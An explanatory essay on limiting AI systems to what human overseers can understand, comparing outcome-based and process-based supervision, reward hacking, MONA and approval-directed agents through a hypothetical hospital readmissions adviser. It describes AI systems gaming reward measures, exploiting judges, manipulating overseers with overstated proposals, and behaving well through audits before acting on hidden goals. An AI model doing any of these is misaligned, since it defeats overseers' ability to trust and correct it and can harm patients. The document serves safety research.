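# Human Comprehensibility as a Deliberate Limit on AI Capability

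## What it means to limit AI to what people can understand

Modern AI systems get much of their skill from training in which a program scores their attempts and the behaviour that scores well becomes more common. This training often produces methods that no person designed and that experts cannot always follow. Developers have mostly accepted this in order to get a capable system. Some proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing harm, would instead limit AI systems to what the people responsible for them can understand, even if that makes the systems less capable. A rule of this kind is a *comprehensibility limit*.

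Medical researchers faced this choice in the mid-1990s, with much simpler software. They were comparing models that predict which pneumonia patients will die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. But a less accurate system in the same project, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because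 of that rule would have put them in serious danger.

The networks had almost certainly learned the same thing, and the team knew several ways to repair it. They still rejected the networks and used logistic regression, because nobody could find out what else like it the networks had learned.

### The definition and its test

A comprehensibility limit is a rule under which people refuse a step, action or training signal that would improve an AI system's performance, because the overseer cannot understand how it would do so. The overseer is the person or group that judges the system's work, with whatever tools they use. A hospital that turns down a model for its price, or for an error it has already found, is not applying the limit, since its reason is something other than a lack of understanding.

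Comprehensibility is a deliberate limit when a system's designers would insist on it even if an opaque model performed as well or better. Many AI systems are understandable only because the understandable version happened to work best, so their designers would have no reason to keep it once an opaque model performed as well.

The pneumonia team passes easily, since it gave up accuracy with its eyes open. Twenty years later the same problem had become a harder case to classify. Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up small, separate effects:

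risk score = constant + f(age) + f(heart rate) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each term depends on only one or two facts about the patient, so a doctor can see on a graph that the asthma term shifts the prediction in the wrong direction, and redraw it. On the pneumonia data this model scored 0.857, slightly better than the opaque methods it was compared with. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783 and the best opaque method scored 0.784. A hospital that chooses the readable model today may be applying a limit or may just be choosing a good model. We can't tell which from its choice until an opaque model performs clearly better.

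The definition also depends on what "understand" means. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding as a commitment to a connected body of information that rests on fact, responds to evidence and lets a person draw further conclusions. The paper turns this into five abilities that an assessor could test: to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. A manager who can only repeat an AI's summary of its plan would fail most of these tests, while one who can say beforehand which patients the plan will not help would do much better. The method allows simplifications, which the paper calls "felicitous falsehoods", provided they are true enough for the decision being made.

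Checking a result is much easier than understanding it. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Two mathematics organisations confirmed the proof the next day, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes millions of lines of code that mathematicians could hardly read. Checking also has pitfalls, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends some tests before anyone relies on Lean code that an AI wrote.

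### Rewards, and how they go wrong

The limit is easiest to understand by looking at how developers now train AI. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers then improve it by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt with a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

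*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes a very simple case of this. The developers rewarded a preliminary model, R1-Zero, equally for giving a correct answer, which a program could check, and for putting its working between two markers. They did not score the working itself. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style account, notes that the model's responses grew longer and its answers improved during training. The working came out as text that a person could partly follow, but the developers had not required this, so by the test above its readability was incidental. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language only when it trained the finished R1.

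When a task takes several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning aims at the sum of the rewards along the way:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A step that earns nothing by itself still gets credit for the later rewards it leads to. Through this credit, a trained system learns to act with foresight and also develops plans that nobody had in mind.

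A reward only stands in for what people want, so a model can get a high score in a way its designers did not want. This is called *reward hacking*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers apply reinforcement learning to language models, treats it as a frequent result of training on imperfect measures. DeepSeek had seen neural networks used as judges be exploited through reward hacking in large training runs, so it avoided using one to judge its model's reasoning. The standard remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that this works only if somebody can recognise the behaviour as bad.

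### An adviser on readmissions

Suppose a hospital asks an AI adviser to reduce its readmissions, meaning patients who return within 30 days of going home. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, fines hospitals whose readmission rates for certain conditions are higher than expected. People have already shown, without AI, that a hospital can lower its rate by keeping returning patients "under observation" instead of admitting them. These patients do not count as readmissions, even if they are in the same ward with the same staff.

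*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examined 8.9 million hospitalisations from the years around the start of the fines. For the conditions that could bring a fine, the readmission rate fell by 1.48 percentage points on the official count, but by only 0.66 points when observation stays were included. More than half of the official improvement was therefore due to how stays were classified. The official count also showed these conditions improving by 0.35 points more than the rest, a difference that disappeared when observation stays were included. This doesn't prove that hospitals cheated, because other Medicare rules were pushing patients into observation over the same period. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* also cites researchers who think the rise in observation stays was too small to explain the fall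 in readmissions.

Suppose the adviser is trained with a reward for every drop in the official rate. It might learn to recommend that a nurse phone each patient two days after discharge, which is what the hospital hoped for, or it might learn to recommend observation status. It might also find ways to keep sick people from coming back at all, and some critics of the fines have warned that cutting necessary readmissions could lead to deaths. Or it might recommend a strange combination of changes to discharge days, ward assignments and the order in which patients see staff, after which the rate drops and nobody can say why.

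A comprehensibility limit makes a difference in cases like the strange package. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same dilemma through AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. In Go the reward cannot mislead, because winning is the goal itself, but a hospital's reward can. The package may be a real discovery or may exploit a gap in the count that no one has spotted, and the hospital has no reliable way to tell. Under the limit, the hospital rejects it. If it was a discovery, patients are worse off. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same drawback, since it also rules out incomprehensible strategies "that happen to be very good".

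### Four things that may have to be understandable

A hospital that wants an understandable AI adviser has to decide which aspects of it must be understandable. The main proposals differ in which of four aspects they restrict.

One is the *output*, which here is the recommendation. The hospital would act only on advice whose point it understands. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a similar rule. Before taking a consequential action, the AI must get approval from a person who really understands the rationale, with a quiz to check this if necessary. This kind of restriction belongs to the argument about steering. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies a related rule inside AI companies. If the people responsible for a piece of research cannot explain it to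 an auditor without AI help, work on it stops until they can.

Another is the *steps* that led to the output. Process supervision restricts these by having an overseer judge whether each step is sensible, without waiting for the result. Factored cognition restricts them further by cutting the task into pieces small enough for a person to do or check. A complete log of the adviser's steps would not be enough, because people might not understand it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability, meaning someone can reconstruct what a system did, from legibility, meaning someone can understand it.

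The *training signal* is the source of the rewards. Some methods restrict it by rewarding a step based on the overseer's approval in advance. The adviser's reward would then depend on what the overseer expects a recommendation to achieve, not on how the readmission rate changes afterwards. Process supervision also affects the training signal when developers use its judgments for training.

Finally, a limit can apply to the *medium* in which the system reasons. Some proposals would keep a model's chain of thought, the text it writes on the way to an answer, in readable language. This would rule out latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's internal numbers and never appears as words.

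A system can satisfy one of these requirements and badly fail another. The adviser could give a recommendation in plain English based on a calculation no one can read. R1-Zero wrote its reasoning as text, but DeepSeek rewarded only its answers and format during training. Bodkin and colleagues' strict standard requires a deep understanding of a project's design, code and process, but not an explanation of the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the industry cannot yet provide one. The requirement that "humans must understand the AI" is therefore rather vague until someone specifies what they must understand.

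### Neighbouring ideas

The most closely related idea is *scalable oversight*, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as the search for ways to reliably supervise systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. Some researchers set up adversarial contests between AI systems to help a weaker judge. Others train a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgments and study how much of the strong model's ability they can draw out. Both approaches treat weak human judgment as a defect to overcome. Farquhar and colleagues explain the contrast with the image of a spotlight on the strategies human experts can understand. Scalable oversight tries to widen the spotlight, while a comprehensibility limit keeps the AI inside it. The two work well together because fewer strategies have to be refused when experts can understand more of them.

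Some methods can belong to either category, depending on why a developer uses them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists process supervision as a scalable oversight method because it can outperform outcome supervision at mathematics. Under this test, a developer who adopts process supervision for that reason has no comprehensibility limit, unlike one who would keep using it even after it began to perform worse.

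Capping an AI system's computing power is different from limiting it to what people can understand. The policy proposal Keep the Future Human calls for global limits on the computation used to train and run AI, but a model well under such a cap can still be entirely opaque, like the pneumonia networks of the 1990s. Building AI for a single narrow domain does not guarantee that people can understand it either. The pneumonia networks were narrow, and AlphaGo, which played only Go, baffled the best Go players in the world.

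An off switch is not a comprehensibility limit either, because people can turn off machines they do not understand. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) distinguishes comprehension, the human ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, from control, the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension has failed.

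### Why accept the limit, and why it would bind

Supporters of a limit give three reasons for it. First, a system that is not rewarded for measured outcomes gains nothing by gaming the measure, which is part of the research organisation Ought's case for supervising a system's process. Second, overseers can catch errors and sabotage only in work they can follow. Third, even if the AI were perfectly reliable, people who did not understand its work could not really decide where that work should go next.

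Limiting AI to what people can understand would not reduce its capability if people could understand everything a capable AI did. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they cannot, even in principle. He claims that for some of an advanced AI's decisions, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

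Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or refuses loans based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred, with every weight in the network, would be accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. An explanation with only the top two would be readable but wrong, since the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have gone differently without them. Yampolskiy generalises this by treating an explanation as a compressed copy of the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only half as many of N − 1 digits, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions therefore have no full explanation shorter than the model that produced them. He adds that people have limited intelligence and a short-term memory of about seven items, while a machine could hold a trillion.

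The argument proves less than it appears to. No human expert meets the standard of full accuracy. Yampolskiy himself observes that people cannot explain how they recognise a face. If understanding allows simplifications that are true enough for the decision, as Barrett and colleagues hold, a lossy explanation may be adequate. The counting argument shows that incompressible decisions exist, but not that they are common or that they are the ones a hospital cares about. Yampolskiy also cites Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof, but he grants that his translation of decisions into such statements need not preserve their meaning, so it is unclear what the theorem implies for a discharge plan.

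AlphaGo's move and the Riemann proof are better evidence that a limit would sometimes restrict what AI could do, though experts came to understand the move after the game. An overseer who has no time to read the adviser's plan is also in much the same position as one who can't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is beyond an expert's understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

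Yampolskiy considers a comprehensibility limit under which an AI would try to make only decisions that it knows it can explain. He writes that the AI would then not be making the best decision, which "may have safety consequences and so should be discouraged." He also warns that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation will not be able to tell when the answers become wrong or manipulative.

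## Supervising how the work is done instead of how it turns out

In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published an essay for Ought, which was then building an AI assistant for researchers. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the *outcome-based* end, developers adjust every part of a system together until its final results score well. At the *process-based* end, they build the system out of tasks that a person can understand, and they supervise each step of its reasoning directly.

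MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, belongs at the outcome end because its developers trained its three networks together to win. One network turns what the program observes into an internal state, another predicts how a move will change that state, and a third estimates how good the state is and which moves to consider. The training did not require the internal state to match anything a chess player would recognise, even though this design looks like a readable model of the game.

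Engineers could not launch a thousand James Webb Space Telescopes and keep the design that worked. They trusted the telescope because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it. Archaeologists who date the first stone tools can't check their answer either. They work out the age of the sediment around the tools, partly from iron-bearing minerals that preserve the polarity of the Earth's magnetic field when the sediment was deposited.

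Ought's main example is a literature review. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them could follow this procedure:

1. Clarify the question: which kind of iron, which benefits, and how the answer will affect the decision.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. Ask of each paper whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
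4. Discard every paper that fails any of these tests.
5. Combine the remaining papers into an answer. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

The essay describes this as "far from a great process", but an overseer can judge each step without knowing whether iron supplements work. For example, anyone with some training can tell whether a trial was randomised. Dividing the work into such steps is called factored cognition, which Ought regards as the fundamental problem in building a process-based system.

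Many tasks allow a choice of position on the spectrum. Ought imagines an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring:

| Position | How developers train the adviser |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | They reward decisions that look good in hindsight, by business returns or another long-term measure. |
| In between | They train it to imitate choices that people made in advance, then let an opaque predictor of long-term results choose among options that look about equally good. |
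| Process-based | They train it to imitate actions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools for a thorough evaluation. |

Ought prefers supervising process for two reasons. First, many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. For example, nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast of a vaccine's effects. A developer who supervises process for this reason gives up no performance, so the choice is not a comprehensibility limit. Second, a system gains nothing by gaming a measure it isn't trained on. Developers who act on this reason do give up performance, because it applies even where outcome data is plentiful and training on it would raise the score.

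### The argument against rewarding outcomes

The second reason rests on three premises:

1. A measured outcome is only a proxy for what people want.
2. Strong optimisation finds the places where the proxy and the real aim part.
3. When an overseer judges a step in advance, on grounds the overseer understands, a route that nobody understands earns no reward.

If all three hold, a system trained on such judgments has no incentive to exploit flaws in the measure that nobody has noticed.

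The hospital from the previous section satisfies the first premise, since it can lower its official readmission rate just by keeping returning patients under observation. But the premise does not always hold. A user who can check an answer in seconds has little reason to care how a machine reached it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) recommends rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process otherwise.

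Whether the second premise holds depends on how hard the system searches and on how much each option would improve the measured result. Suppose better care could cut the hospital's official rate by two points at most, while relabelling patients could cut it by ten. An adviser that tries a few familiar ideas may settle on phone calls from a nurse, but one that tries thousands of combinations will probably end up relabelling patients, because that earns the largest reward. If relabelling could cut the rate by only half a point, the same search would lead to better care.

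Some experimental evidence supports the role of strength. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a news recommender that was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. It could raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The simulated users became more interested in the topics of articles they were shown, and used the service less if they disliked the top articles. A more powerful training method produced more accurate recommenders that also changed their users faster. This extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that level, the more powerful method changed users less than ordinary training did. Because the researchers built the opportunity to change users into the simulation, the results don't show how often real measures have such gaps.

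For the third premise, imagine that the head of discharge planning rates the adviser's proposals before anyone acts on them. She rates nurse phone calls highly because she expects them to catch patients who have mixed up their medicines. She rates the strange package of discharge days and ward assignments low because she can't see why it would help. The package would have cut the official rate, but the adviser never gets credit for that. Uesato and colleagues make the same argument about an assistant that talks repeatedly with the same users. If developers reward it for total satisfaction, it may push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

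The third premise is more limited than it may seem. Hospital managers already know the observation status trick, and an overseer worried about fines could understand it and still approve it. Process supervision removes the reward for exploits that overseers do not understand, but not for those they understand and like. Krueger and colleagues also point out that removing the reward for an action does not forbid it. The adviser might still suggest something harmful by chance, though training would not encourage it to do so.

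A hospital could instead keep rewarding outcomes and fix the measure, for instance by counting observation stays, but it can only fix problems it has noticed. Uesato and colleagues ask how anyone would determine that a system had influenced its users' preferences. A hospital would have similar trouble proving that a plan had discouraged sick people from coming back.

### An overseer can be fooled too

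An overseer's judgment is itself a proxy for how good a step is. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) discusses a version of process supervision he learned from Holden Karnofsky. Overseers sometimes stop an AI just before it carries out a proposed step, judge how reasonable the step looks, and use only that judgment for training. Byrnes says this would train the AI to propose steps that look better than they are. He expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseers can't check them.

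Karnofsky replies that a tendency to oversell proposals is not the kind that leads to an AI escaping human control. Byrnes tentatively accepts this. An AI that manipulates overseers into giving it a high score seems to him much less dangerous than one that manipulates them into helping it escape.

That is a good reply if the worry is catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for a hospital. An adviser that has learned what its overseer likes may recommend a well-argued discharge checklist that does nothing for patients. Training on outcomes would at least have penalised a checklist that failed to reduce readmissions. Process supervision therefore lowers the risk of plans that work in unknown and harmful ways, but raises the risk of plans that sound right and do not work. Which is worse depends on the task. A useless checklist wastes money, and the hospital will notice after a year or so that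 readmissions have not changed, but it may never notice that a plan reduced readmissions by keeping sick people away.

Better tools for the overseer would help, and Ought includes them in its process-based adviser. The hospital can also keep measuring readmissions without using them in training, but it then has to decide what to do with the results.

### Outcomes can return through selection

Suppose the hospital trains four advisers entirely on overseers' ratings, tries each on different wards for a year, and keeps the one with the lowest official readmission rate. No training run rewarded a lower rate, but the hospital has selected for it. If one of the four happened to recommend observation status more often than the others, the hospital would probably keep that one.

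Krueger and colleagues tested a laboratory version of this problem. Their learners played a game over many rounds, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracted half a point from a learner's reward in that round and added a full point in the next, while defecting did neither. The researchers set γ, the weight on later rewards, to zero, so the learners' own training ignored everything after the present round. The learners nearly always defected when they were trained in the ordinary way, as expected when only the present round counts.

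The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the learners often came to cooperate. Their own training still gave no weight to the future, but a learner that had cooperated in the last round started the next one a point ahead, so cooperators tended to avoid being replaced. Moving learners between separate copies of the game largely prevented cooperation from developing, because the benefit of cooperating then went to the next learner to play that copy. Moving learners this way did not work well in the news simulation.

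How much this matters depends on how often developers select and from how many candidates. A hospital that chooses once among four advisers can only exploit a gap that one of them had already found. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million scored attempts, and every step shifted the model towards whatever had scored well. Ought considers the world "likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based when AI becomes transformative, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation. It does not specify how small, and the experiment with copied learners suggests that the effects of repeated selection can add up even when each round is crude.

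Outcomes can also influence supervision through the overseer's own judgment. Uesato and colleagues observe that a person who rates reasoning steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to how such steps have turned out. After a year in which plans heavy on observation status lowered the official rate, the head of discharge planning might start to rate such plans more highly. She should be allowed to learn from results, since that is how doctors find out what works, but a reasonable rule would let results change her ratings only once she can explain why a plan worked. She would then raise her rating for phone calls after hearing that nurses had caught dangerous drug combinations, but not for a package whose only merit was that the official rate fell afterward.

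### Each step comes from a black box

Process supervision also does not specify what happens inside a step. Ought concedes that neural networks are always partly outcome-based, because training sets the numbers in every layer to whatever makes the network as a whole work well. Even if each component of a system has a clear role, every component can still be a trained black box.

Byrnes develops this objection with an AI that is looking for a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks, then prints a first step, which is to list the technical approaches and what their materials cost. It then thinks again and prints a more detailed step. A reader sees an orderly process, but each line is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. Byrnes writes that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game". Karnofsky's version would even let the AI think for five hours in a way no person could follow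 and then propose sending an email, as long as it had no contact with people or the internet while thinking.

Byrnes concludes that if developers never reward an AI for the effects of its actions in the world, as under this arrangement, they can't accidentally reward it for small, unnoticed grabs for power and so teach it to make larger ones. But he thinks another problem remains. Hours of productive thinking require an AI to plan, invent strategies and anticipate its auditors. It may also acquire preferences about the distant future, because its expectations about the future help it predict what an overseer will approve. Such an AI could behave well through years of audits and then act on those preferences in a situation unlike any in its training. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. The disagreement depends largely on guesses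 about how future AI will work, and Byrnes says readers with different expectations may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

Ought would reduce the danger by making the opaque components smaller. Limiting each component's opaque computation and the unreadable memory passed between steps leaves less room for extensive hidden knowledge. At a hospital, for example, one network might answer only whether a patient's second stay was for the same condition as the first. Nobody could read the network's internal numbers, but a nurse could check a hundred of its answers in an afternoon. No similar check exists for a network that answers the question "How should we reduce readmissions?" Byrnes agrees that very small components would ease his fear of betrayal, but he doubts that a system made of them could do much useful work.

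### Two experiments in mathematics

The first experiments on process supervision used school mathematics, where researchers can check both answers and steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on 7,118 math word problems and tested it on another 1,319. In the most outcome-based version, they had the model write many solutions and trained it on those with the right final answer. In the simplest process-based version, they trained it to imitate full solutions written by people.

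They also trained *reward models*, networks that score solutions. One kind learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The other learned from people who had marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 labels for individual steps. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers chose among them either by taking the most common answer or by weighting each solution by its score from a reward model. They then counted wrong answers and also asked people to look for faulty reasoning behind right ones:

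| How the model learned | How researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
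| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome-based and process-based models got similar numbers of answers wrong, but the process-based ones reasoned better. One problem asked how many masks a man needs for two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. An outcome-trained model correctly found six masks a day, but then explained that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12. The measurements of faulty reasoning are rough. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if it counted only solutions that both human raters faulted, and 31.7% if it counted all those that either faulted.

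Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulation raises users' reported satisfaction, and a hospital's readmission rate is open to the same problem.

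Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error in most of them. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying these:

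score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

One doubtful step therefore lowers the score of the whole solution. When this reward model was used to choose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of a representative set of 500 test problems. It beat both a reward model trained on final answers and a vote for the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. On questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for the vote.

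The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Step-level feedback again did better. Lightman and colleagues think this is because it locates the error. If the feedback is only that a twenty-line solution failed, the reward model has to infer which line was wrong.

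They describe the result as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance lost by using a safer method, and here the method they considered safer also performed better. Ought's argument is one reason they give for considering it safer. But the experiment did not test a comprehensibility limit, because the team measured success by correct final answers and nobody had to choose between a solution people understood and a better one they didn't.

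Both experiments also used final answers. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct answer to each problem, and mostly showed them convincing solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues started training their step-level reward model from the one trained on final answers. They also ran some versions through five rounds of reinforcement learning and kept the round with the fewest wrong final answers. These choices were sensible for teams that wanted more right answers as well as sound steps, but a team that wanted to forgo outcome optimisation would have avoided them.

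### What developers did next

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, but deliberately did not use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Such training puts much more pressure on a reward model, because the writing model keeps changing in whatever direction scores well.

DeepSeek tried step-level rewards early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research ideas develop, recounts the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the judge needed repeated retraining. This confirms in practice the objection about fallible overseers when the overseer is a neural network. It does not show that people would be as easy to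 fool, but people could not have judged the steps at the scale required. OpenAI's 800,000 labels cover 75,000 solutions, and R1-Zero produced about seventy times as many attempts.

DeepSeek rewarded final answers instead. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward *r* became an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than the others in its group:

A = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

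When an attempt had a positive advantage, training made everything in it more likely, including any bad reasoning that happened to precede a right answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. Both of these later scores are much higher than the average human competitor's.

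*DeepSeek-R1* also gives a principled reason for not supervising the model's reasoning. It argues that training a model to copy human reasoning caps its performance at the level of the examples and prevents "the exploration of superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Ought had feared that developers would reward methods nobody understands, but DeepSeek wanted to leave room for such methods. It had little reason to worry about a misleading measure on problems whose answers a program can check.

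Researchers still work on step-level rewards, mostly to make models learn faster. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that these rewards help identify which parts of a solution earned the reward, but that models trained directly on them learn to exploit quirks in the judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that automatic answer-checking replaced a learned judge, which a model can game and nobody can read, with a program. Using a learned judge for steps brings both problems back, so the paper has a program check each step too, by testing whether the step takes and returns the kinds of data it declares.

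*LeanPRM* (2026) keeps a learned judge but bases its training on Lean, the proof-checking language. The judge reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and labels each step correct or incorrect. Its reward depends on the share of correct steps it accepts and the share of incorrect steps it catches, so it can't do well by approving everything. It gets no reward if its verdict on the whole proof contradicts its step labels. This may make the judge harder to fool, but it still judges steps by their correctness, so a model trained on its verdicts would be rewarded for a valid step whether or not any person could follow it.

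An AI that acts in the world has no equivalent of Lean to check each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* observes that in such tasks it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Some researchers mix outcomes into step scores even in mathematics. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) takes the ordinary score for a step, completes the solution from that point, and adds a bonus if the final answer is right. The bonus is smaller for steps further from the end. Farquhar and colleagues' method does not allow such step rewards, which are "reverse-engineered from outcomes". A hospital that scored each of its adviser's steps by the readmissions that followed would still be rewarding the adviser for a lower official readmission rate.

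## Rewarding each step by an overseer's approval in advance

A developer can avoid this problem by scoring each step before anyone knows what it led to. In *Approval directed agents*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) described an agent that works entirely from such scores. The agent, Arthur, estimates the rating his overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, shortens this to taking the action the human operator would consider good "upon reflection".

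In a game of chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even where better ones exist. An action has to look good to both of them, so Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less able. Christiano argues that Hugh still has reasons to use Arthur instead of playing the game himself. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings, so he can oversee many agents at once. The predicted ratings can also reflect more thought than Hugh has time to give each move. Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, and a program that makes billions of these decisions well could be much smarter than he is.

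Hugh has to rate actions by what Arthur could have known at the time. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to whichever action is actually best and a 0 to everything else, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is very probably the best action. Hugh should instead give a high rating only to a crossing that Arthur knows is safe, or penalise a collapse far more heavily than a delay.

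Christiano expects such an agent's failures to be mild. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh will soon notice. By contrast, an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

This proposal does not strictly limit the AI, Arthur, to actions that its overseer, Hugh, can understand. Hugh may use powerful computers and hindsight to rate Arthur's actions. If Arthur is built from many small parts that each follow Hugh's approval, the whole may make decisions "too subtle for Hugh to understand", which Christiano counts as an advantage.

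### Cutting off the credit from later steps

A Google DeepMind team turned approval into a training method with stricter rules, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In *myopic optimization*, a step earns no credit during training for what happens after it. *Approval* is the overseer's advance rating of a step.

At each step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest expected value of

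rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA keeps the immediate reward and replaces everything after it with the overseer's approval, aᵢ:

rᵢ + aᵢ

Both formulas account for a step's later effects, but ordinary training uses the effects that actually followed, while MONA relies only on the overseer's prediction of them. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' game also received no credit for later rounds, but they had no overseer's approval in its place.

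Suppose the hospital's adviser makes two proposals, a month apart. It could first propose that nurses phone discharged patients, then that they extend the calls to weekends. Or it could first propose reserving Ward 6 for returning patients, then moving them there. Nobody has noticed that Ward 6's software records every patient as under observation. The rewards below are illustrative drops in the official readmission rate, in percentage points, and γ is 0.9.

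| First step | Reward now | Reward after second step | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses phone patients | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Reserve Ward 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The adviser learns to reserve Ward 6 under ordinary training, although the reservation achieves nothing by itself. MONA trains it to start the phone calls instead, because the head of discharge planning expects them to help and can't see what reserving Ward 6 would contribute. She doesn't need to suspect the software for this to work.

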